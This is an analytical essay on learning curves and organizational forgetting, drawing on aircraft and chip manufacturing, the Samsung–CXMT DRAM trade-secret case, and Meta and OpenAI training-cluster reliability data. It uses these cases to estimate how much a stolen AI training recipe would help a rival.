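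The same difficulty affects the L-1011, because parts tend to run short when a manufacturer speeds up after a slump, which is also when it has to work with new and reshuffled people. Its suppliers have probably laid people off too, so a late part may result from forgetting at another firm. Kleiner and colleagues know the factory floor better than Benkard did, and their evidence is strongest for the MD-80, where they had the company's own figures. For the L-1011 they used a stand-in for those figures, which weakens their case. Lockheed probably did forget something, but the estimate of 4 percent a month is probably too high.

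### Workers or the plant

Whether experience fades depends partly on where a company keeps it. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed data from a car assembly plant, including the number of defects in each car. The plant ran only one shift when it started on its new models, and defects fell quickly over the first weeks. It then added a second shift of workers who had not been through that period, and they started at about the defect rate the first shift had reached by then. If the know-how had been held by the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate.

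Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important in finding problems but did not retain most of the resulting knowledge. The plant had systems for measuring and improving productivity. Once someone had noticed that a part kept going in crooked and managers had changed the tool or the procedure, the next person at that station benefited. This agrees with Mishina's account of the B-17 plant and suggests that Lockheed left too much to individual memory.

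A company that wants to protect its lead therefore faces a tradeoff. Putting know-how into procedures and software preserves it when engineers leave, but also lets a thief copy it. If the know-how exists only in engineers' heads, that thief can't take it, but the company loses it when they leave, quite possibly for a rival.

However, the second shift had advantages that a thief would not have. It worked on the same line with the same tools, after the first shift had dealt with the line's faults, and it could ask experienced people in the building for help. In AI, it would be closer to a new team taking over a cluster that already runs well, while a company with stolen files and an untested cluster is more like the first shift.

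### Whether a leader stays ahead

Forgetting helps a newcomer catch up only if the newcomer builds as much each month as the established firm, which may be able to prevent that.

*Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) models this with two competing firms. A firm gains know-how when it makes a sale, and its costs fall, down to some minimum. In every period it may also lose know-how, and it sets its price with both effects in mind. The paper shows that forgetting does more than slow the firms' learning. When firms both learn and forget, they may price very aggressively and one may come to dominate the market, which cannot happen in the model with learning alone.

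Without forgetting, a firm that has fallen behind can catch up slowly. Every sale permanently adds to its experience, and eventually both firms reach the minimum cost. With forgetting, a firm that sells too little may never reach that cost. Suppose firms retain 96% of their stock of experience each month (δ = 0.96), and costs stop falling once the stock reaches 80. A firm that makes four units a month can reach that level, because its stock will level off at 100, but a firm that makes two a month never will, because its stock will level off at 50. The leader therefore has a reason to cut its price and take sales from its rival, since each lost sale also leaves the rival with less experience.

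The model can also have several equilibria. With the same costs and the same rates of learning and forgetting, the two firms may share the market or one may dominate it, depending on how each expects the other to behave. Even perfect estimates of δ and the learning rate would not always be enough to predict whether a lead will last.

In this model, the second firm gets its practice by filling aircraft orders, so a competitor can take that practice away by winning the orders. A company that copies an AI recipe gets its practice by training models, which it can keep doing with money from investors or a government even if it sells very little. Price cuts would therefore do little to hold it back. To keep it inexperienced, the leader would have to rely on something that limits how often the rival can run a large cluster, such as a shortage of chips.

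## Memory chips: learning from rivals, and a manufacturing process that leaked

A company that is behind can also learn from its competitors' production, with or without their permission. There is evidence of both from makers of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that serve as working memory in computers and phones. Factories make these chips on silicon discs called wafers, using very expensive machines to add, pattern and remove thin layers of material in about 600 steps. As in AI training, the gains come mainly from engineers' adjustments.

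The main measure of success is yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that a factory may throw away as much as 90 percent of its output of a new chip at first, and less than 10 percent once it has experience. Yield accounted for roughly 80 percent of the cost of making one common type of memory chip in 1982.

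Yield is hard to raise because losses multiply. If each of 615 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only 54 percent survive, but if each ruins one in ten thousand, 94 percent do. The steps also interact, so a layer that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until another machine has to cut through it. The nearest equivalent to yield in AI training is effective training time, since both measure how much of an expensive plant's work is usable. But chip engineers have the big advantage of being able to test thousands of wafers a month, while an AI developer may train only one or two very large models in a year.

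### What a rival's chip is worth

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no data on each firm's costs, so they inferred them from the market price and the firm's share of sales, on the theory that a firm with a larger share earns a larger margin. In their model, a firm with 18 percent of the market has costs 10 percent below the price. They then estimated how costs fell with experience, which they defined as

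E = Q_i + α(Q_c − Q_i) + γ(Q_w − Q_c)

Q_i is the firm's own output of that generation to date, Q_c is the output of all firms in its country, and Q_w is world output. If α and γ are 0, a firm learns only from its own production. If both are 1, it learns as much from a rival's chip as from its own.

The learning rate averaged 20 percent, the same as Wright's figure for aircraft, and α averaged 0.28. The average γ was 0.32, so a firm learned over three times as much from one of its own chips as from one of a rival's. Firms seemed to learn as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

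Suppose ten firms have each made 100 million chips, and each chip a rival makes adds 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own. Each firm's experience is then 100 + 0.3 × 900, or 370 million. An eleventh firm that has made nothing starts at 0.3 × 1,000, or 300 million, and its first chips cost only about 7 percent more than everyone else's. If only one firm had made chips before it, the newcomer would start at 30 million against that firm's 100 million, and its first chips would cost 47 percent more. In both cases, it must make 70 million chips to match the experience the leaders had when it started. An AI latecomer is probably somewhere in between, since only a few companies have trained models on the largest clusters.

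This arithmetic assumes that the newcomer can enter the market, and the data cover only firms that did. Irwin and Klenow also could not tell how the learning spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or shared what they knew, or firms may have paid for the knowledge through joint ventures. The estimates for single generations are also fragile. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the learning rate fell from 18 percent to 1 percent for the 1-megabit chip and rose from 19 percent to 32 percent for the 4-megabit chip.

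Very little experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next. It clearly helped in only two of seven comparisons. In those two, making one old chip gave a firm as much useful experience as making 0.36 and 0.13 of a new one, respectively, far below the 0.70 that Benkard estimated for two versions of the L-1011. When the industry moved to the 64-kilobit chip, seven firms that were new to DRAM entered and five others left. The method may miss some carry-over because it gives each firm its own baseline cost in every generation, and that baseline would include the effect of any general skill at running chip plants. But if the result holds even roughly for AI, a leader loses part of its advantage whenever the industry moves to new hardware.

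### Moving a process between a company's own plants

Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, so they could not test whether a firm's second factory benefits from what its first has learned. They quote opposing views. Yui Kimura, who studied the Japanese industry, thought the learning carried over only partly, because yields depend on conditions in each plant. Engineers at IBM wrote in 1982 that their plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, shared every improvement at once. But the plants did much more than exchange instructions. They held regular reviews of what was lowering yields and compared the two sites in minute detail, and the engineers credited "hard work on both sides of the ocean."

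Intel has gone further with a policy it calls "Copy Exactly!" When Intel moves a chip process to another factory, engineers must reproduce everything that might affect the result, including the machine models and settings, the pipework, and the gas and chemical supplies. They need approval for any change, even an apparent improvement. Intel reasons that nobody can predict which small difference will lower the yield.

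Intel's policy does not show how much yield a less careful copy would lose, because delays in chipmaking are so expensive that Intel might copy everything even if most differences were harmless. Still, Intel thinks written instructions are not enough, even though it owns both factories, has all the records and can send the original engineers. The findings of *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* on lost knowledge also come from firms that were moving their own processes. An AI developer's code is easier to copy exactly than a chip plant, and a rival may be able to buy the same model of chip. But the rival will still have a different building, network and set of faulty parts.

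### The process plan that left Samsung

Samsung became the first company to mass-produce 10-nanometer-class DRAM in February 2016, after five years of research that cost 1.6 trillion won (well over a billion dollars), according to Shaik (2025), *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*. Its version was 18 nanometers, a rough measure of the size of the chip's features. A few months later, the Chinese city of Hefei and the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming founded ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which had no manufacturing process of its own.

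South Korean prosecutors say CXMT set out to get Samsung's DRAM manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes their account of a plan from August 2016 called Project Hefei. Under the plan, CXMT would obtain Samsung's "process recipe plan" by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

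A process recipe plan lists the machines, materials and conditions for every step, in order, so it covers more than an AI recipe does, as did the files an engineer took about Google's clusters. Investigators say that a Samsung engineer, identified in Korean reports only as Park, copied the plan's information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016 and then joined CXMT.

Much of the detail comes from the testimony of Jeon, who worked at Samsung for 28 years and then handled equipment investment at CXMT. *100% 삼성 것* (Chae, 2026) summarizes a Korean newspaper's report of that testimony. Jeon described CXMT's own first plan as poor. After Park arrived, the company quickly completed all 615 steps, and their order hardly changed after that. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for a production line at once, spending 1.5 trillion won. Jeon testified that no company would do that unless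 it was sure its process would work, and that he was therefore certain the plan was Samsung's.

His account of the failed first plan is evidence that practical experience is not enough. CXMT had already hired people from Samsung, and the prosecutors say it tried to make 18-nanometer wafers from their collective memory before it had the notes. If that is right, experienced people could not reconstruct the 600 steps without the notes.

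The courts have so far confirmed part of this story. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison. It found that he had joined the scheme and had used Samsung's technology knowing it had leaked. He denied this throughout the trial but confessed on appeal that September. The confession may shorten his sentence, and his certainty about the plan rests on an inference from the equipment order.

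The day after Jeon's sentencing, the Seoul High Court gave Kim, who had run CXMT's first development office, six years and four months for acquiring Samsung's trade secrets and handing them over. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*, prosecutors had accused him of leaking data on seven critical processes. The court was judging his appeal for the second time because the Supreme Court had ruled that leaking a secret is a separate crime from using it.

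No court has tried Park, who is hiding in China. Most of Jeon's co-defendants say they did not know that anyone had taken the plan illegally. They say Samsung veterans developed the process by pooling what they remembered. But Chae reports that investigators searching a server in 2022 found a file of photographs of Samsung's plan.

### What took so long

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
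| February 2016 | Samsung starts mass production at 18 nanometers | Press reports |
| September 2016 | Park copies the process plan | Investigators |
| 2018 | CXMT orders a full line of equipment | Jeon |
| 2019 | CXMT announces its first mass production | CXMT |
| 2023 | CXMT mass-produces 18-nanometer DRAM | Prosecutors |

CXMT needed more than six years to get from the notebook to mass production, so copying the process took longer than Samsung had needed to develop it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Samsung already had chip factories and decades of experience, while CXMT had to build a factory first.

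Building and equipping the factory probably account for no more than the first three years. Project Hefei allowed 23 months from obtaining the plan to making 10,000 wafers a month. Kim Hee-won (2026), in *메모리 1군 진입*, reports that CXMT announced mass production of its first-generation chips in 2019. Those chips were less advanced than Samsung's. TechPowerUp, in an article on the chip analysts TechInsights, puts CXMT's first generation at 23 nanometers and its second at 18. So by 2019 the company could run a complete process and sell the chips, but it needed about four more years to match what Samsung had done in 2016.

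Missing equipment explains little of those four years. The best-known machine that Chinese firms have been unable to buy uses extreme ultraviolet light to draw very fine patterns, but Samsung made this generation without it (Shen, 2016, *Samsung starts mass producing 10nm class DRAM*). The main US export rules arrived only in 2022 and matter more for later chips, because they stop suppliers from shipping or maintaining machines for DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometers. Tom's Hardware expected this to make it particularly hard for CXMT to improve its yields.

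That leaves up to four years for adapting and tuning the process, the part of the work closest to making up for missing operating experience. DIGITIMES reports that the development work included testing and validating Samsung's technology, some of it under Yang, whom Chae identifies as head of a second development team. Prosecutors say members of that team earned three to five times their Samsung salaries for four to six years. CXMT probably would not have paid that much for so long if the notebook alone had been enough.

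Four years is a rough figure that could be too high or too low. CXMT may have been short of money or customers for part of that time, and the prosecutors' date may mark when production became large rather than when it became possible. But CXMT also had more help than most thieves would. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) trace its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents, and its leaders have spoken of obtaining 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's documents.

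It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. Wang and colleagues think he supplied knowledge the documents lacked about which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to turn a memory cell that worked in the laboratory into one a factory could make in volume. A rival that stole an AI recipe but could not hire anyone who had used it might need longer than CXMT did.

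### Selling chips with a low yield

Even after CXMT reached mass production, its yield seems to have been poor. The market-research firm Counterpoint estimated CXMT's 2024 yield at 52 percent on its main process, which was in the same class as Samsung's 2016 process, according to a Korean article reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Counterpoint's estimate for the three leading producers was 90 percent, on a process three generations newer. At those rates, CXMT had to make about 1.7 times as many chips to get the same number of good ones.

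The figures for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, are much less reliable. In December 2024, TrendForce's *Chinese DRAM Giant CXMT Reportedly Achieves 80% DDR5 Yield* relayed a claim that CXMT's yield had risen from 50 to 80 percent. Fan and Li's *South Korean press challenge CXMT's 80% DDR5 yield claims* cites a Korean outlet that put it at 10 to 20 percent. By August 2026, TrendForce was relaying reports of 90 percent, which would be close to the leaders' yields.

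Wang and colleagues are more doubtful. CXMT's profit margins were low in 2024 and 2025, so they suspect that yields on its fourth-generation process are still below the usual 85 to 90 percent. They also estimate that CXMT's cost per bit of DDR5 is more than 30 percent higher than the three leaders'. Older equipment could account for some of that gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of experience alone either.

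An inexperienced company can keep going for years if somebody pays for the waste. In 2023 CXMT's gross margin was minus 113 percent, meaning it spent $2.13 to make each dollar's worth of chips it sold. Funds backed by the city of Hefei had supplied about 80 percent of the money for the first phase, and they stayed invested. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, largely because a worldwide memory shortage pushed up prices. An AI developer with enough money could similarly make up for poor operations by paying for a longer training run.

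CXMT has had more trouble with high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors. Wang and colleagues model a yield of about 35 percent for the chips and 70 percent for stacking them, so about a quarter of the output works. Kwon (2026), in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증*, cites a Reuters report from October 2026 that puts CXMT's yield on a newer version at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean firm SK Hynix. Samsung's 18-nanometer plan probably contained little about stacking, so CXMT has had to learn it some other way.

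In ordinary DRAM, though, CXMT has been catching up. It was about seven years behind Samsung at 18 nanometers, but TechInsights judged it to be about three years behind after examining its 16-nanometer chips in early 2025. *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) puts its market share at 1 percent in 2022 and 7.6 percent in early 2026. The notebook cannot explain much of this later progress, because it described a process Samsung was already running in 2016. Wang and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to CXMT's engineers, many of whom had worked for foreign firms. The company had 7,491 research staff by September 2026, over 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *We’ll Pay Five Times Your Annual Salary* (Cho, 2026).

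## Meta: from 1,000 to 100,000 chips in one company

Outsiders have to guess at CXMT's yields, but Meta has published counts of what stopped its training jobs on about 1,000, 16,000 and 32,000 chips. It has also described a test on 98,000. This is enough information to calculate failure rates at different sizes and ask how much of the change in those rates came from practice.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

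At the end of 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B in an attempt to copy OpenAI's GPT-3 from the paper OpenAI had published about it in 2020. OpenAI had kept the model itself private. Meta's researchers matched GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, and took most of the architecture and settings from OpenAI's paper (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). OPT-175B was a dense model, meaning it used all its parameters on every token. The largest dense model Meta had previously released had 13 billion parameters.

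Lockwood reports in *OPT-175B* that the job ran for about two months on 992 chips, in a cluster that Meta rented from Microsoft. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the job and ran tests to find the bad server. They removed more than 100 servers during the job, which used 124 at a time. Zhang and colleagues infer that the software restarted the job automatically at least 70 more times.

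Lockwood estimates from the amount of arithmetic the model needed that the job was running 52 to 59 percent of the time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts the share of time lost to failures higher, at 56 percent.

The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, also shot up at times and did not recover. The engineers found they could rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and making each adjustment to the parameters smaller. They had to choose a checkpoint where certain internal signals still looked healthy, and they learned which signals to watch as they went. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back.

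OPT-175B more or less succeeded as a copy of GPT-3. When the prompts contained no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. It lagged further behind when the prompts included examples. Meta's team, which had little practice at this scale and didn't have OpenAI's code, lost about half of its cluster time, or about a month of a two-month job. Meta then released its code and the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook, so later teams could read about many of the same faults.

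### Llama 3 on 16,384 chips

Within two and a half years, Meta was training on more than 16 times as many chips. Besides the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned ones, mostly for work such as firmware upgrades or changes to the data. Meta traced about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419, or 35 percent (the paper gives 30.1 percent, which doesn't match its count), and the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. The cluster still spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training.

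Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software dealt with the rest. Per server-day, the OPT engineers restarted their job by hand more than 150 times as often. This comparison favors Llama 3, because a restart by hand may not count as a "significant" intervention. Even so, it is the largest change in Meta's figures, and most of it comes from software that others could copy. One of the main tools, which logs every exchange of data between chips to help locate hangs, comes with PyTorch and is available to anyone.

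The training recipe had also improved. The loss rarely spiked, and nobody had to intervene to correct a divergence. Someone who stole the training settings would get that stability too.

Other problems were specific to the site. Midday heat changed the cluster's speed by 1 to 2 percent. When tens of thousands of chips stopped or started together, the data center's power demand swung by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. A company with a stolen recipe could read about these problems in Meta's paper, but it would still have to solve them with its own building and electricity supplier.

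### Working out the failure rate

Llama 3 ran on 2,048 servers with eight chips each. It had 419 interruptions in 54 days (110,592 server-days), or 3.8 per 1,000 server-days. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3 for the later job on about 32,000 chips, 39 percent lower. But that job used twice as many servers, so it was interrupted about nine times a day, or every 2.6 hours, compared with every 3.1 hours for Llama 3.

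| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 992 | 16,384 | About 32,000 |
| Unexpected interruptions per 1,000 server-days | 13 to 15 (hardware only) | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Hours between interruptions | 13 to 14 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Effective training time | 44 to 59% | Over 90% | 95 to 97% |

The last two columns are not enough to establish a learning curve, because a curve can be drawn through any two points. If Meta's experience is measured by the server-days in these two jobs, it grew 3.7-fold, or 1.9 doublings, and the 39 percent fall implies a learning rate of 23 percent, close to Wright's figure for aircraft. This calculation ignores everything else Meta ran in those years.

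The causes, again per 1,000 server-days, give a better idea of what changed.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| Chip's high-bandwidth memory | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Software bug | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Communication timeout | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Corrupted or invalid numbers | 0.05 | 0.13 |
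| Device on the server's internal (PCIe) links | Not listed | 0.41 |
| Operating-system fault or reboot | Not listed | 0.26 |
| Everything else | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Total | 3.79 | 2.30 |

A drop in failures from faulty chips accounts for nearly four-fifths of the improvement. The rate of all other failures fell by only 13 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning chips. Part of the drop may come from how failures were classified, because some of the PCIe failures in the later job also involved chips reporting errors. If all of those were counted as faulty-chip failures, the faulty-chip rate would still have fallen by more than half.

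Meanwhile new problems appeared that experience with the old faults would not have prevented. A firmware bug stopped some solid-state drives from saving data, and PCIe failures, previously negligible, became the second most common cause.

### How much of the improvement was experience?

Failure rates at two Meta research clusters differed without any obvious difference in experience. Meta operated the clusters at the same time, with the same design and the same type of chip, which was older than Llama 3's. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on one and 2.3 on the other. They suspect that the first cluster's jobs worked its chips harder. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.8, while those of Llama 3 and the later job differ by a factor of only 1.6.

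The rate also varied widely within the first cluster, where its 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over 11 months. A driver bug raised it in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links raised it again in the summer of 2024. Between those two periods, it rose after the team added a new health check, because the check detected a fault that had probably been there all along. A more careful operator can therefore report more failures than a careless one. This may be why interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers more than doubled between Llama 3 and the later job.

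Differences in hardware are less of a problem for the comparison. Both jobs had failures in HBM3 memory, so they probably used the same generation of chip. But a later cluster may have had chips from better production batches, or its operators may have had more time to remove bad ones before the job began.

Kokolis and colleagues report stronger evidence of learning in their work on "lemon nodes," servers that keep causing failures but pass the ordinary health checks. Researchers had been avoiding servers they distrusted from past experience, but their choices were only weakly related to which servers failed. The team instead looked at each server's history, including repair tickets, time out of service and the job failures it had caused, and set thresholds from 28 days of data. The method identified 40 servers, fewer than 2 percent of either cluster. Afterward, the share of large jobs that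 failed dropped from 14 percent to 4 percent.

Meta made that improvement without a new generation of chips or network. A rival could copy the method, and perhaps even the thresholds, but it would have to collect records on its own servers to find the bad ones. Going by Meta's 28 days, collecting them would take about a month.

### Testing for wrong answers

Engineers cannot find the servers behind silent data corruption just by training the same model twice and comparing the results. Chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so rounding makes the results diverge even between healthy servers.

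Salpekar and colleagues get around this with a deterministic test, which should give exactly the same result every time. They run a small training job on a single server and feed it the same data in the same order. They turn off the fast routines whose results can vary, and stop the software from choosing between routines as it runs. They save the model after a fixed number of steps, repeat the job on that server and on others, and compare the saved copies for differences, which point to a hardware fault.

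The method is simple enough to copy from a one-paragraph description, but it takes servers away from training and can miss intermittent faults. *LLM-PRISM* explains that some defects cause errors only at particular voltages or clock speeds, so a server may pass the test and fail later under a heavier load.

### Training that continues through a failure

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues use a figure of 18 minutes, which implies 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, nearly three times the rate of their own 32,000-chip job. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. The implied rate is very close to the 6.5 on Meta's older research cluster, so the figure may come from there. Another possible explanation is that a cluster spread over several buildings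 fails more often per server.

If stops came every 50 minutes, Meta's existing design would spend 80 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 44 percent if they came every 18 minutes. A training run that needs 90 days of useful work would take 113 days at 80 percent and 205 days at 44 percent. At 96 percent, Meta's best figure, it would take 94 days, so a rival that could only manage 80 percent would finish about three weeks later.

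Meta's answer was to stop restarting the whole cluster. The new design divides the chips into groups called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. The large test used 12 replicas of 8,192 chips each, in four buildings. After each step, which takes about 20 seconds, the replicas combine their adjustments to the model so that all the copies stay the same.

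When a chip fails, the other replicas wait up to a minute for it and then drop its replica from the group. Each remaining replica checks whether all its own chips received the combined adjustments. If they did, it moves on; if not, it discards the adjustments and retries the step.

The failed replica meanwhile gets a replacement server and restarts. It copies the current model directly from a healthy replica while that replica works on the next step, because the last checkpoint is now behind the others' training. At the end of the step, it contributes an adjustment of zero, since it did no training, and receives the other replicas' adjustments. It then has the same model as the rest and joins in normally.

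Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 chips by killing one replica. Training stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it returned. They estimated 80 percent effective training time with a failure every 18 minutes, but that estimate allows only three minutes for both stalls. They seem to have assumed that two fixes made after the test will work, one for a bug and one for a system that smooths out power demand. With the measured stalls, the figure would be about 72 percent.

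Meta's researchers ran the experiment only once, and briefly, because they could not get the chips for longer. To check whether losing replicas harms the model, they had to use small models on 256 chips. They found no lasting effect and expect the same at full size. So even Meta had very little experience running 100,000 chips as a single job when it wrote the paper.

Meta got some of the benefit of practice more cheaply by simulating a huge cluster on ordinary processors, which passed messages without doing the real arithmetic. The simulation showed that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut that to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the real cluster also took 0.7 seconds. A rival could do the same without owning 100,000 chips. But this method doesn't find faults in the code that runs on the chips themselves, and it didn't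 prevent the two problems that lengthened the stall in the live test.

Much of the rest is for sale or already public. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's communication software cut start-up time by a factor of up to 11 on 96,000 chips, and Meta has released the code. Meta also bought a better network, which can carry more than a third of the traffic the chips can send between distant parts of the cluster, up from a seventh in the Llama 3 cluster. Some of the know-how has left with people, since two researchers who co-wrote the paper on the 98,000-chip test now list other employers. Google has reported that its training continues on fewer chips after a local failure, while ByteDance, which also publishes failure counts, has described using the older design.

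### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's largest model disappointed even though the company's clusters were running well when it was trained. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) previewed the model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was training on 32,000 chips. Meta said Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. It also used Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

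In May the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly and that Meta had delayed its release from June to the fall or later. Senior executives blamed the team that built Llama 4, according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta had finished training the model by July but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to a New York Times report cited in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. Lockwood's *Llama 4* concludes that Meta abandoned Behemoth.

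The training job that Salpekar and colleagues describe may well have been Behemoth's. They don't name their model, but like Behemoth, it had two trillion parameters and was trained on 32,000 chips. If it was Behemoth, the cluster did useful work at least 95 percent of the time on a model that Meta decided not to release.

The model FLOPs utilization was much less impressive. Meta reports that each chip training Behemoth performed 390 trillion operations per second, using 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. That is only about a fifth of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100 chip with such numbers. Llama 3's training had reached about twice that share with a simpler design.

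Nobody at Meta has publicly explained what went wrong, and the company had changed many things at once. Llama 4 was its first family of models to use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Meta trained the models on text, images and video together, used more than twice as much data as for Llama 3, and had to overhaul the later stages of training for Behemoth. Its experience of keeping chips running probably carried over well to the new model, but its knowledge of how a healthy model behaves halfway through training may have carried over much less.

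A company that stole a proven recipe would be in the opposite position from Meta, with a design that works and a cluster it doesn't yet know how to run. Meta's figures suggest that not knowing how to run a cluster sets a company back less than not having a working design. The figures aren't conclusive, because someone who had trained several good models might have noticed earlier that Behemoth was falling short, and that judgment is also part of operating experience.

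Meta then rebuilt its AI team "from the ground up," according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, which expected short-term setbacks as a result. The next large model, code-named Avocado, did better in internal tests than Meta's previous one but worse than Google's Gemini 3.0, released in November 2025. In March 2026 Meta postponed Avocado until at least May, according to another New York Times report, cited in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. The delay could be a sign of organizational forgetting, since so many of the staff had changed, but the old team had also been struggling. Meta has not published failure counts from the new team's clusters that would show whether the skill of running them survived.

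## OpenAI: GPT-4.5 and the effort to rebuild pretraining skill

OpenAI has not published interruption counts like Meta's, but its staff have openly discussed the people and time that pretraining takes. In April 2025 they described how hard it had been to train GPT-4.5, then their largest model, and how easily they could now repeat an older one. By the end of that year, the company's research chief had described a six-month effort to build up its pretraining skill. OpenAI may therefore have lost some of what it knew, as Lockheed seems to have done when the L-1011 became harder to build.

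### Two years for one model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes as the company's largest model so far. In April, chief executive Sam Altman interviewed three of the people who built it. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on getting models to learn more from the same data. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes the video of the interview.

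The team wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. They started about two years before the interview, when they knew a large new cluster was coming, and spent roughly the first year preparing. They did several very large trial runs. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a big one, so they checked whether each gain persisted as the model grew. Six to nine months before training began, the model's designers started working much more closely with the systems engineers so that the model's structure would suit the machines.

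OpenAI began training GPT-4.5 with many problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have taken too long. No single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to spread the job over several, which the software used to train GPT-4 could not do without major changes. The hardware was also new, and a new generation of hardware fails much more often in its early months, before engineers understand the causes. A schedule based on the later, lower failure rate will be too optimistic.

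At first, the team's status page showed that the training run would finish in about two years. That estimate fell as engineers fixed problems, and some changes they made during the run helped more than they had expected. Preparation took about one of the project's two years, so the run and everything after it must have taken roughly a year, which means the engineers cut the original estimate by at least half during the run.

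The value of a stolen copy of the code would have depended heavily on its date. A copy taken on the first day of training would have been a system that needed two years to finish on OpenAI's own machines, while one taken at the end would have included most of the fixes.

Tootoonchian thought training GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what the staff could manage on that system. For another tenfold increase, he wanted software that could keep a run going through failures with less work from the operators. Meta later tested such software on 98,000 chips.

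The team also spent a lot of time watching the model's loss to judge whether it was learning properly. One member compared reading the noisy signals to reading tea leaves. By the team's own estimate, about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless. A new team with the same charts would have less idea which signs to ignore. Stopping to investigate all of them would lose cluster time, but ignoring them all could waste the run.

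### The torch.sum bug

During the run, the engineers had several unsolved bugs that seemed unrelated. One was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps, which a busy team could easily have dismissed. They voted on the most likely cause, and the correct explanation got the fewest votes.

The fault was in torch.sum, a function in the PyTorch library that adds up numbers. OpenAI used its own fast routines for most of the arithmetic but fell back on PyTorch's for a few minor operations, so the job ran PyTorch code that most users never reach. An engineer noticed this while reading the code and found the faulty line, and a single fix cleared up all the outstanding bugs. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the fault had also been silently producing wrong results.

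People who had trained some of the world's largest models ranked the right cause last, so experience was little help in guessing it. They found it because they had tools for telling a hardware fault from a software bug, and because they refused to leave a rare crash unexplained. A thief could copy the tools and would get the fix along with the code, as with Hugging Face's random seeds. But with different chips or data, the job could run other code that nobody has tested, and the thief's engineers would then need the same persistence to track down any bugs.

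### A handful of people for an old model

Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had also taken hundreds.

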